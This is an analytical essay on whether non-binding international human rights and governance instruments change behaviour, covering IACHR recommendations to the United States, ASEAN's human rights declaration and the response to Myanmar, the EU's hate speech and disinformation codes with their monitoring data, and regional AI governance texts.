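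A case about Cubans who arrived in the 1980 Mariel boatlift follows the same pattern. In 2001 the Commission found against the United States for holding them indefinitely. In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled, on the basis of an American immigration statute, that the government could not detain such people without limit. That December, according to the IACHR's *Case 9903, Report Nº 51/01, Rafael Ferrer-Mazorra et al. (United States)*, the US government still told the Commission that it "disagreed with and declined" the recommendations and denied any violation. It repeated this position in 2007 and 2009, and the IACHR kept the case as pending. By 2023 the compliance rating had risen to partial. US conduct had moved toward the recommendations while the government denied any obligation to follow them, so the compliance was not visibly an effect of the recommendations.

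The Commission can also ask a state to act urgently before it decides a case. It calls these requests precautionary measures, and in death penalty cases it uses them to ask the state to postpone the execution. In May 2014 it asked the United States not to execute Russell Bucklew while it considered his petition. Missouri executed him on 1 October 2019, after the Commission had ruled in his favor, according to the IACHR (2019). The IACHR (2020) described a similar sequence for Lezmond Mitchell, the only Native American on federal death row. The Commission granted precautionary measures in July 2017 and later published a report on his case, and the federal government executed him in August 2020. Both men lived for several years after the Commission's requests, but their appeals in American courts were also under way, and nothing indicates that the requests caused the delay.

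The federal government sometimes responded to foreign opinion. It executed only three people between 1988 and 2003, then nobody until 2020. *IAC's Reports on Capital Punishment Petitions* (2022), a law review article, links the pause after 2003 to international pressure, including cases against the United States at the International Court of Justice. Any restraint this pressure produced ended when the first Trump administration carried out 13 federal executions in its last months in office.

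Successive U.S. governments have rejected any duty to comply for much the same reason, that the Declaration is a statement of principles and the Commission's findings under it are therefore advice. The United States still answers petitions and attends hearings, and the Commission commended it and seven other states for efforts to implement recommendations in 2019. In some cases the United States also disputes the Commission's right to consider the subject. In March 2026 the Commission held a hearing on American attacks on suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. State Department spokesperson Pigott (2026) replied in *IACHR Thematic Hearing On U.S. Counternarcotics Operations* that the matter fell under the law of armed conflict, which the Commission had no competence to apply, and that the hearing interfered with two cases in American courts.

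### The ASEAN Declaration and its limiting clauses

ASEAN set up its human rights commission in 2009, before it had a declaration for the commission to apply, and asked it to draft one. Leaders of the ten member states adopted the declaration in Phnom Penh in November 2012.

Much of the ASEAN Declaration repeats the UN's Universal Declaration of 1948, but three of its general principles weaken the list of rights that follows. Article 6 requires people to balance rights with "corresponding duties". Under Article 7, rights are universal, but governments are to consider them in their regional and national context, with regard to political, cultural and religious differences. Article 8 allows limits on rights for reasons including national security, public order and public morality. Several rights also depend on national law. Article 11, for instance, prohibits taking life "save in accordance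 with law", so a state that executes people under its own statutes can argue that it complies.

Critics, including UN officials and campaign groups in the region, argued that these clauses put the Declaration below existing standards. The leaders responded with the Phnom Penh Statement, signed the same day as the Declaration. It commits them to implement the Declaration in line with the Universal Declaration and the human rights treaties that each state has joined. This helps in principle, but the Statement is no more binding than the Declaration, and governments that have joined few treaties promise less under it. A 2016 proposal to agree on an interpretation of the Declaration's articles failed, so each government remained free to interpret the limiting clauses in its own way.

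The American Declaration also has limiting clauses. It devotes ten articles to duties, including the duties to work and pay taxes, and makes all rights subject to the security of others and the general welfare. It has no equivalent of the ASEAN clause on national context. Otherwise, the main difference is that the IACHR has spent decades deciding what the American clauses permit in particular cases, while nobody in Southeast Asia has had the authority to do so.

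### How AICHR handles complaints

AICHR's founding document, its terms of reference, charges it with promoting and protecting human rights but also commits it to consensus and to non-interference in members' internal affairs. The political scientist Dewi Fortuna Anwar said at a consultation in Malaysia in September 2025 that the mandate had "more brakes than gas" (AICHR, 2026).

According to Edmund Bon, Malaysia's representative and AICHR's chair in 2025, the commission receives, reviews, verifies and responds to complaints. Others at the meeting considered this inadequate. The secretary of Malaysia's national human rights commission called for a formal complaints system, which would matter most in countries without a national commission. AICHR has no power to investigate, to find that a state broke a promise, or to recommend a remedy and check whether it is carried out.

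In 2023, three organizations that help migrants and victims of trafficking complained to AICHR about compounds in several ASEAN countries where gangs held people and forced them to commit online fraud. When families could not pay ransoms that could reach $19,000 or more, their relatives faced beatings, electric shocks and starvation. Just Security's *The Limitations of AICHR's Non-Binding Procedures* reports that AICHR largely left the matter to national anti-trafficking laws and police cooperation. Consensus should have been easy, since no government openly defends trafficking and the victims came from several member states. If AICHR could not produce a joint response to this complaint, it is unlikely to produce one when a government is the accused.

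### Myanmar after the 2021 coup

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters within weeks. On 24 April ASEAN leaders met the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, in Jakarta and announced a Five-Point Consensus. It called for an immediate end to violence, dialogue among all parties, mediation by an envoy of the ASEAN chair, humanitarian aid, and a visit by the envoy to meet everyone concerned. In the accompanying statement, the leaders mentioned calls to release political prisoners, but they left this out of the five points.

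The army soon said that it would consider the points once the country was stable. Protest turned into civil war, and the army went on bombing towns and villages held by its opponents. The first envoy, from Brunei, canceled a visit in 2021 because the generals would not let him meet the detained elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. His Cambodian successor went in 2022 and did not meet her either. Some aid arrived, mostly through channels that the army controlled. The generals thus allowed the parts of the plan that did them little harm and ignored the parts that threatened their hold on power. As with Nicaragua and the Democratic Charter, they did so even though the wording, including "immediate", was clear.

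ASEAN penalized Myanmar by excluding Min Aung Hlaing from its summits from October 2021 and inviting only a non-political representative. In 2023 it also agreed that the Philippines would take Myanmar's turn as chair in 2026. These steps departed from ASEAN's core principle of non-interference and went further than its response to earlier abuses in Myanmar, including the expulsion of hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. ASEAN has no procedure for suspending a member, but the AU's suspensions in the same years did little more than ASEAN's measures to restore civilian rule.

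The ASEAN Declaration and AICHR had almost no part in this. AICHR issued press releases in its own name on the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and on the earthquake that struck Myanmar and Thailand in 2025. But only groups of individual representatives made statements on the 2021 coup in Myanmar and the army's execution of activists in 2022. This is because AICHR acts by consensus and Myanmar keeps its seat, so Myanmar's representative can block any collective statement about the country. He also urged caution about stronger complaint procedures at the 2025 consultation.

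In June 2022 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, who held the ASEAN chair, asked Min Aung Hlaing to spare the condemned men. Myanmar's army hanged four prisoners the following month. Hun Sen's appeal failed, as the IACHR's requests did for Bucklew and Mitchell. The IACHR did, however, publish findings on whether the state had violated the two Americans' rights, and ASEAN has published nothing comparable for the four men in Myanmar.

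### The defenders' case and the stalled review

Defenders of the ASEAN Declaration compare it with what came before. For decades after its founding in 1967, ASEAN treated human rights as a domestic matter that members did not raise with one another. The Declaration and AICHR made the subject a normal item of business. Rosario Manalo, who helped draft AICHR's terms of reference for the Philippines, told the 2025 consultation that ASEAN had "started without knowing anything" and that the founding vision had been partly realized. Bon cited the legal scholar Tan Hsien-Li's view that AICHR has gradually "adapted" its mandate by making scrutiny of members a regular practice. The consultation also supports the defenders' point, because Dewi and others said in front of government representatives that AICHR lacked independence, and AICHR printed the criticism in its own report.

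The other claim is that the Declaration led to further instruments. ASEAN adopted a binding convention against trafficking in 2015 and a declaration on the right to a healthy environment in 2025. Both subjects appear in the 2012 text. The trafficking convention is weak evidence, because ASEAN already had a declaration on trafficking in 2004 and most members had joined the UN's protocol on it. The environment declaration is more likely to descend from the 2012 text, which names the right, but it is also non-binding and relies on the same commission to promote it.

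It is also unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. Dewi traced ASEAN's interest in human rights to democratic change inside the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia. If that is right, the Declaration and AICHR partly reflected a shift that domestic politics had already produced.

AICHR's mandate has not changed since 2009. Its terms of reference required foreign ministers to review it after five years. The commission assessed itself in 2014 and 2021 and sent recommendations to the ministers. In 2019 senior officials called for a panel of experts to carry out the review, but by June 2025 only Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had nominated anyone. Bon noted that a review could also confirm the status quo. Laos's representative defended the present design as a deliberate decision by ASEAN's leaders.

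Proposals for change were modest in 2025 and 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, suggested letting AICHR visit countries, investigate, publish reports and follow up on them. Just Security considers a court too ambitious for now and instead recommends compulsory reporting, peer review, or limits on participation in some ASEAN meetings for states that fall short. It sees 2030 as a plausible date for binding instruments, an idea Bon has promoted. Any of these changes needs the agreement of every member, including those that an investigation would harm most.

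### What a complaints body adds

The IACHR has to deal with complaints from anyone who writes to it, so the people affected can decide what it examines. In 2025 it held the United States responsible for the torture and death of Anastasio Hernández Rojas, a Mexican man who died in 2010 after border agents beat him and used an electric shock weapon. The US Justice Department had closed its investigation in 2015 without charges. The Commission asked the government to reopen it and to change its rules on the use of force. A member government would probably not have strained its diplomatic relations over the case, but the complaint process was slow, and the finding came 15 years after his death.

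Complaints also turn vague promises into specific ones. It is hard to monitor compliance with "Every human being has the right to life", but easy to check whether a state followed a recommendation to review one man's sentence. The Commission can therefore publish compliance figures, which is partly why the American record looks bad. Nobody can produce similar figures for the ASEAN Declaration.

A body like the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) cannot give a powerful state a reason to obey. It depends on member states for most of its money and cannot impose sanctions, and the United States has faced few visible consequences for ignoring it. Making its rulings binding might not have changed much. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the death sentences of about 50 Mexicans whom officials had not told of their right to contact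 their consulate. The judgment was binding under treaty law, but in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce it without an act of Congress and that the president could not order Texas to obey it. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. He had also complained to the IACHR, so neither the binding judgment nor the non-binding procedure prevented his execution.

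The changes that occurred in the United States came through its own courts. The IACHR's findings are therefore most likely to matter where domestic judges, legislators or prosecutors are willing to use them. Officials in Chile and Colombia, for example, have carried out some of its recommendations.

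## The European Union's voluntary codes for online platforms

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has used voluntary codes since 2016 to influence how online platforms handle harmful content. The signatories are companies, which Shelton's case studies suggest are harder to regulate than states. Unlike most voluntary texts, the code on illegal hate speech has a numerical test, which outside groups have run eight times in nine years.

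### The 2016 code on hate speech

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online with the European Commission in May 2016. The Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* lists eight services that joined later. They were Instagram, Snapchat and Dailymotion in 2018, the French gaming site Jeuxvideo.com in 2019, TikTok in 2020, LinkedIn in 2021, and the messaging app Viber and the streaming site Twitch in 2022.

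The code is three pages long and contains 12 commitments. The main one is to review the majority of reported posts within 24 hours and remove those that are illegal hate speech (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*). Most of the others are too vague to test, such as the companies' promises to have clear rules against incitement, train their staff and work more closely with civil society groups.

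In the code, "illegal hate speech" has a legal meaning based on a 2008 EU decision, which required member states to criminalize public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, color, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Under a 2000 EU directive, platforms already risked liability if they did not promptly remove illegal content they knew they were hosting. The code mainly added an undemanding deadline. A company could meet it by reviewing 51 percent of reports within a day and leaving the rest for a month.

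### How civil society groups test the companies

A few months after the code was adopted, the Commission added a test. For about six weeks, civil society groups and a few public bodies look for posts they consider illegal under their national laws. They report each post as an ordinary user would, and record how quickly the company reviews it, whether it removes the post and whether it replies. If the company ignores the report, they can resubmit it through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organizations whose reports the platforms have agreed to prioritize. The Commission then publishes the results, with figures for each large platform.

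Much of the design came from Germany, where the youth protection organization jugendschutz.net had tested whether YouTube, Facebook and Twitter kept promises they made to the justice ministry. The method is stronger than the self-reporting that follows an African peer review, because neither the companies nor the Commission collects the data. But Michalon notes that both have an interest in results that make the code look effective.

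In the first round, twelve organizations in nine countries sent 600 reports, according to The Brussels Times' *Combatting illegal hate speech on the internet*. The European Commission acknowledged in *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016) that the companies reviewed too few of them in time to meet the target. The companies have met it on average in every round since.

| Results published | Time of the test | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
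|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | Late 2017 | over 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | Late 2019 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | March–April 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | March–May 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| April 2026 | November–December 2025 | 57.7% | 60.6% |

Only the share reviewed within 24 hours measures compliance, because the companies never promised to remove a particular share of what the groups reported.

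Removal rates differed widely between companies. Twitter removed less than half of the reported posts in each of the first seven rounds, ranging from 19.1 percent in 2016 to 49.8 percent in 2021. Facebook's rate rose from 28.3 percent in 2016 to 87.6 percent in the round published in 2020, then fell to about 70 percent. These figures come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), the factsheet for the seventh round.

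### Limits of the test

The companies probably know when the groups are testing them. The Commission tells them roughly when a round will take place, and several testers told Michalon that platforms can also detect an unusual pattern of reports. One person interviewed in 2019 said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew, but doubted that this changed how they treated the reports.

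Other tests suggest that it did. Between 2018 and 2020, sCAN, an EU-funded group of civil society organizations, ran its own rounds at other times of the year. With few exceptions, the companies removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. In a 2020 text published by EUbusiness, the Commission acknowledged that some companies had "slightly to significantly" lower removal rates outside the official round. A later project, SafeNet, tested five platforms continuously in 2023 and 2024, with between 1,700 and 7,200 reports for each, and found that most of the companies fell well short of what they had promised.

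The official figures are therefore best read as a measure of what companies can do when they expect to be monitored. The gap is also evidence that monitoring affects their conduct, as one would expect if they comply to protect their reputations.

The sample is also small and uneven. The testers sent 4,543 reports in 2021 and 3,634 in 2022, very few compared with what users post, and the Commission does not present them as statistically representative. In 2022 Snapchat, Dailymotion and Microsoft received no reports and Jeuxvideo.com received seven, so the series contains no useful evidence on whether these signatories kept their commitments. Results also vary by country. OpCode, a project by groups in five countries, found that platforms had assessed 98 percent of its reports in Estonia and Slovakia but 2 percent in Romania. An EU average can therefore change just because the mix of participating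 countries or platforms changed.

Measured removal rates also depend on which channel testers use to report posts. In late 2018, the removal rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for posts reported through trusted-flagger channels than for those reported by ordinary users, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. By 2022 the gap was 25.4 points, which implies removal rates of roughly 83 percent for trusted flaggers and 58 percent for ordinary users.

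More fundamentally, the removal rate treats removal as the right answer, even though no court checks the testers' judgment of what is illegal. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the testers on 15.5 percent of reported posts, Instagram on 16.4 percent and YouTube on 3 percent. The companies have an interest in disagreeing, but the testers campaign against hate speech and may also err in one direction. In the same round, 15.5 percent of reports concerned hatred based on sexual orientation, which the 2008 EU definition does not cover, although many national laws do. A company that removed every reported post would score 100 percent, even if some of the posts were legal. The test has no control sample of lawful posts, so it cannot show how often companies remove too much, which was a main worry of the code's free-speech critics.

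### Why the scores rose until 2019

The most likely explanation is the threat of legislation. When the first results came out, Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, warned that the Commission could legislate if the companies did not act faster. Germany passed its own law in 2017, which required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and set fines of up to €50 million. The share of reports that companies reviewed in time rose from 40 to more than 80 percent between late 2016 and late 2017, while Germany was passing its law and the Commission was deciding whether to propose one. This fits the motive of pre-empting regulation that Shelton described.

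The companies also had other reasons to improve. In 2017 major advertisers left YouTube after their ads appeared beside extremist videos, and platforms were hiring moderators worldwide. The Commission's monitoring rounds did not test any company outside the code, so there is no comparison group to separate the code's effect from these other influences.

Part of the improvement may have come from cooperation that the code set up. In Michalon's surveys, which covered 27 organizations in 2019 and 23 in 2022, about two thirds of the groups said the code had developed their relations with the platforms significantly or considerably. One recalled that after 2016 "the platforms came and looked for us". TikTok offered trusted-flagger status to the testers soon after joining in 2020. Without the code, companies would have had little obvious reason to contact these particular groups at that moment,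 so this is the code's clearest effect, though it concerns working relations and not the amount of hate speech online.

### Why they fell after 2019

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cannot explain the poor 2022 results. The testers finished on 13 May, and Musk bought the company on 27 October, then dismissed about half of its staff within days. The Commission published the results four weeks after the purchase. The other big technology companies also announced their largest job cuts after the testing ended, so those cuts cannot explain the results either.

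Commissioners suspected a lack of resources. In the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), Jourová urged platforms to dedicate "sufficient resources" to the task, and Didier Reynders, who had asked companies a year earlier to reverse the decline, observed that they had not fully done so. Neither gave staffing figures.

The pandemic is a more plausible explanation for the first part of the fall. Companies sent many of their moderators home in March 2020 and relied more on software. The OpCode groups also thought that false claims about the virus had distracted platforms from hate speech. But the pandemic's effect should have faded by spring 2022, and the share of reports reviewed in time fell more in 2022 than in 2021.

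The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that now regulates online platforms, may explain more of the decline. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, a few months before the sixth round, and negotiators reached a deal on it in April 2022, in the middle of the seventh. Once the law was certain, platforms could no longer prevent it by scoring well. Pingen (2021) reports in *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* that the Commission responded to the weaker results by calling for more binding rules.

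Two facts count against this explanation. The Commission had announced that performance under the code would serve as a benchmark under the new law, so companies had a reason to keep their scores up. The companies' results also moved in different directions, whereas a cause that affected them all should have moved them the same way. In 2021 Facebook and YouTube removed much less than in the previous round, while Twitter's removal rate rose from 35.9 to 49.8 percent and Instagram's from 42 to 66.2 percent. In 2022 TikTok became faster while all the others slowed down. The end of the legislative threat probably weakened the incentive to comply, but each company's own decisions evidently mattered too.

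Whatever the cause, the fall had no consequences under the code, and no signatory lost its status. The Commission opened talks with the companies on a revised text in March 2023 and called off that year's official testing round. An official told Michalon that the revision was the reason, and someone from a civil society group said the Commission had not wanted to add "extra pressure" during the talks. The Commission instead paid the testers to run unofficial rounds in 2023 and 2024, but did not invite them to the negotiations.

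### The revised code under the Digital Services Act

On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the revised text, known as the Code of conduct+, as a code of conduct under the DSA. Signing is still voluntary, and all 12 signatories remain. For the seven platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, independent auditors now check compliance every year, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark when assessing whether a platform has met its legal duty to reduce risks. Regulators can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar relationship to the AI Act.

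The new text is slightly more demanding. Companies still commit to review most reports within 24 hours, but they also promise "best efforts" to reach two thirds (European Commission, 2025). In the first round, in late 2025, they reviewed more than half but less than two thirds within that time. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) gives a total of 3,356 reports from 41 organizations in 24 member states.

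The 57.7 percent share is the lowest since 2017, but the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the method has changed too much for the results to be compared with earlier ones. The low share is therefore weak evidence that the legal backing made no difference. The platforms tested barely changed, since Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube received all the reports in 2025 and all but seven in 2022. The changes were in how reports reach the companies and which ones count. The exercise now focuses on the reporting procedure that the DSA requires, and companies can classify a report as disputed or as an error. All of them except X did so for a significant share of cases, and many errors seem to have arisen because testers used the wrong channel. Only 241 of the 362 reports TikTok received were valid.

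The International Network Against Cyber Hate, which coordinates the testers, published its own analysis (INACH, 2026). Its sample is smaller, and its removal figures below are for posts reported by ordinary users, so they are only roughly comparable with the Commission's 2022 figures.

| | Reviewed within 24 hours, 2022 | Reviewed within 24 hours, 2025 | Removed, 2022 | Removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
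| Facebook | 63.8% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 60.4% |
| Instagram | 56.9% | 82.2% | 58.4% | 39.2% |
| TikTok | 91.7% | 76.9% | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Twitter/X | 54.3% | 55.0% | 45.4% | 53% |
| YouTube | 83.3% | 19.9% | 90.4% | 26.9% |

On these figures, YouTube accounts for the whole decline in speed. INACH's percentages imply about 1,460 reports, of which 216 concerned YouTube. With YouTube included, platforms reviewed about 61 percent of reports within 24 hours. The other platforms together reviewed about 68 percent within 24 hours, up from 61 percent in 2022.

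YouTube's sharp decline may also be partly an artifact of how testers detect reviews. A tester can tell that a company has reviewed a post only if the company replies or removes the post. YouTube replied to few reports in either year, 13.5 percent in 2022 and 25.9 percent in 2025. In 2022 it removed nine in ten reported posts, so its reviews were still visible. In 2025 it removed far fewer, and INACH found no sign of review for 74 percent of reports. YouTube may have reviewed many of those posts and left them up without telling the people who reported them.

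X, by contrast, did better than expected. Its new owner had dismissed much of the staff and relaxed its rules, yet it reviewed as many reports within a day as in 2022 and removed slightly more. Its earlier record was so weak that it had little room to get worse. Testers in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also reported that X often blocked a post only in their country, which can satisfy national law but is less than the full removal that the groups wanted.

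Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became faster but removed less content. *Something Old, Something New* (Mor and Shany) notes that the company had recently relaxed its hate speech rules in the United States. That change could have affected its decisions in Europe, though INACH also found that Meta often limited a post's visibility instead of deleting it.

The steady decline in the Commission's table may also hide a deeper fall and a partial recovery, because the Commission published no results for 2023 or 2024. INACH found the 2025 results considerably better than those of its previous round, with higher removal rates and faster reviews. Any recovery could be due to the DSA, the return of official testing, or both.

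The DSA itself had put little pressure on platforms by then. It requires them to handle reports in a timely way, but it sets no 24-hour limit, and enforcement is slow. In October 2025, just before the test, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had made it unnecessarily hard for users to report illegal content. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta's promise to fix this became legally binding on 30 November 2026. Reporting a post will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta has four months to make the change. The testers in late 2025 therefore used the old forms.

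The Slovak group digiQ also found long delays with the legal procedure. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through it, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok took half an hour but left up nearly 80 percent of what digiQ had reported. Expert channels worked far better, with more than 85 percent of illegal posts removed.

Binding law can produce higher removal rates. Under a 2021 EU regulation, platforms must take down terrorist content within an hour of an order from a national authority. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports removal in 92 percent of cases. Comparing this figure with results under the voluntary code is unfair, because an official decides that the post is illegal before issuing an order, and terrorist propaganda is often easier to recognize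 than hate speech. Still, the difference suggests that part of the shortfall under the code comes from disagreement over what is illegal, which a deadline cannot resolve.

### The Code of Practice on Disinformation

Most disinformation is legal, so the EU's code on disinformation asked companies to do things the law did not already require. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first version in autumn 2018. They promised, among other things, to cut advertising income for sites that spread falsehoods, label political advertising, close fake accounts and help researchers. The Commission had asked a group of media organizations, academics and fact-checkers for advice, and the group objected that the text had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

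The Commission largely agreed in its first evaluation, in September 2020. It found that companies had applied the code unevenly across services and countries, defined key terms differently, and supplied too little data for outsiders to judge the results. Testers could not have repeated the hate speech exercise for this code, because the companies had not promised to remove false posts. The evidence came mainly from the companies' own reports, which had the same weaknesses as South Africa's reports to the African Peer Review Mechanism.

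In June 2022, 34 signatories adopted a much longer version of the code, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms agreed to report every six months, with data for each country. Each signatory could choose which commitments to accept, so it could withdraw from the code one commitment at a time.

Twitter signed the 2022 version before Musk took over. In February 2023 the Commission criticized its first report as far less complete than the others, and in May Twitter withdrew from the code entirely. The code had no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, responded that "You can run but you can't hide", meaning that the DSA would apply to Twitter in August. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X, formerly Twitter, under that law in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million over its paid verification badges,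 its advertising archive and the obstacles it put in the way of researchers. After leaving the code, X no longer had to report on its promises, but it still had legal duties on some of the same subjects.

X has never left the hate speech code. One reason may be that it would gain little by leaving, since the posts concerned are illegal and the DSA requires it to deal with reports anyway. X did leave the disinformation code, which involved cooperating with fact-checkers and restricting lawful speech, and X's owner opposed this. Downs and colleagues' argument about depth would predict that companies stay in a code that requires little change and leave one that would force them to change course.

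The other large companies withdrew selectively. In January 2025, as the Commission was preparing to bring the disinformation code under the DSA, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube's rankings, and gave up its fact-checking commitments. Other signatories, including Microsoft, also signed up to fewer commitments than in 2022. This is the converse of Raustiala's point about ambitious non-binding targets, since the companies dropped demanding promises once auditors and regulators were going to check them.

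The Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, and it has been part of the DSA framework since 1 July. The European Commission now calls it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether the largest platforms that adhere to it comply with the law. The companies still write their own reports, which for the second half of 2025 include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, but the largest now also face an annual audit of the commitments they kept. The Commission is still pursuing this approach, and in November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, discussed a possible further code on online scams.

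## Regional AI principles and what governments did with them

Governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America have adopted regional texts on AI since 2023. Unlike the EU's hate speech code, these texts have no numerical target or outside testers, so the record consists of what member governments did afterwards. For each new strategy or law, the main question is whether the government was already working on it before adopting the regional text.

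### What the regional texts ask for

| Text | Date | Members | What it asks for | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024, generative AI supplement January 2025 | 10 states (Timor-Leste became the 11th in October 2025) | Companies apply seven principles; governments raise awareness and promote tools | Working group of officials |
| AU Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | 55 states | National strategies, skills, domestic funding | AU Commission |
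| Santiago Declaration | October 2023 | About 20 Latin American and Caribbean states | Ethical AI based on human rights; groundwork for a regional council | Working group led by Chile |
| Montevideo Declaration | October 2024 | 15 governments | Roadmap for 2024–2025 | Regional working group |
| Santo Domingo Declaration | June 2026 | About 20 states | Roadmap for 2026–2027 | Regional working group |

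The ASEAN Guide is mainly for companies that design or deploy AI, and it does not cover generative AI (National Law Review, *ASEAN Publishes Multipurpose AI Governance Guide*, 2024). Its principles are transparency, fairness, security, robustness, human-centricity, privacy and accountability. Its recommendations for governments are modest: they should raise public awareness, promote tools that help companies apply the principles, and set up a regional working group to "drive and oversee" AI governance (ASEAN, 2024).

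ASEAN's digital ministers published the generative AI supplement in January 2025. It covers risks such as deepfakes, factual errors and leaks of private data, and touches on the long-term risks of more advanced models, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*. Members choose whether to follow it. The supplement also promotes generative AI, opening with an estimate that the technology could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the wider Asia-Pacific region through 2038 (ASEAN, 2025).

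The working group now exists, and IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. The projects the page describes are the guides themselves. As with ASEAN's human rights declaration, no independent body decides whether a member has followed the guides.

The African Union's strategy is more demanding, with fifteen actions for 2025 to 2030. Its Executive Council, which represents all 55 member states, approved the text in July 2024, according to Akana and King'ori in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts the non-binding strategy with the EU's binding AI Act. Member states are to write national AI strategies, train people and raise money domestically, while the AU Commission plans the work and holds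 an annual conference on AI safety. In the foreword to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), the commissioner responsible, Amani Abou-Zeid, urged governments to speed up its "domestication", meaning its adoption into national policy. At least the first step is easy to check, by seeing which countries have a national strategy.

Latin American ministers began with a summit in Santiago in October 2023, which Chile hosted with UNESCO and the development bank CAF. They agreed to set up a Chilean-led working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council, according to SpiderHub's *Declarations of Santiago*. Two further summits have each adopted a two-year roadmap. Ministers from 17 countries also signed a separate declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024, two months before the Montevideo summit.

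### Southeast Asia and Vietnam's AI law

Six of ASEAN's ten members (Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines) had national AI policies by July 2024, according to a business bulletin from ASEAN (2024). All six published their first strategies or roadmaps between 2019 and 2022, before the guide existed, so the guide cannot have prompted them.

Singapore's own Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, influenced the guide. Both have the same four parts, which cover how companies should set up internal governance, decide how far humans should be involved in decisions, manage operations and communicate with those affected. Singapore therefore complies almost perfectly with the guide, but little of that compliance is a result of the guide.

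Vietnam has legislated the most since ministers endorsed the guide. The government had already adopted a national AI strategy in January 2021. In June 2024, four months after the guide, its Ministry of Science and Technology issued voluntary principles for responsible AI development. Their nine headings, which include cooperation, controllability and user support, closely follow a list that a Japanese government panel proposed in 2017. The headings do not include fairness, one of ASEAN's seven principles. This suggests that the guide was not the ministry's main source, despite the timing.

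Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It grades AI systems by risk and gives the companies behind them legal duties. The EU's AI Act, which also grades systems by risk, is a more likely model for the law than ASEAN's voluntary guide for companies. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council had foreseen that the Act and the guide would compete. EU governments approved the technical details of the Act on the same day that ASEAN ministers endorsed the guide. The council expected the guide's effectiveness to depend on how closely ASEAN members referred to it in their national strategies, and Vietnam offers little evidence that the guide has been influential in that way.

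Brunei is a better candidate. It was not among the six countries with a national policy, and its technology regulator later produced a national guide to AI governance and ethics with almost the same title as ASEAN's. A regional text can plausibly save a small government the work of writing its own. But Brunei's guide is also voluntary, and few AI developers are based there.

The best argument for the ASEAN Guide is that companies operating in several member states benefit from a common vocabulary. If the guide works by coordination, national rules should become more alike even if no one monitors compliance. So far Vietnam has chosen binding duties while Singapore has relied largely on voluntary frameworks, so the region's rules have diverged on whether companies must comply, which matters most to them. *From Paper to Practice* (2024), a study from Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute,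 says the guide's light approach gives companies flexibility but could make it ineffective.

### Africa and Nigeria's strategy

At least fifteen African countries had national AI strategies by October 2025, according to *From strategy to sovereignty* (African Business, 2025). It names five that published frameworks in 2024 (Ethiopia, Nigeria, Libya, Zambia and Mauritania) and five that followed with plans or drafts in 2025 (Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Namibia, Lesotho and Tanzania). Others, including Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda, had acted earlier.

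If the AU strategy had made governments act, adoption should have sped up after July 2024, but by this count the pace was the same in both years. Ethiopia's cabinet approved its policy in June 2024, a month before the AU acted. This doesn't settle whether the AU strategy had an effect, because the count is small, governments need time to draft a strategy, and the 2025 figure covers only part of the year.

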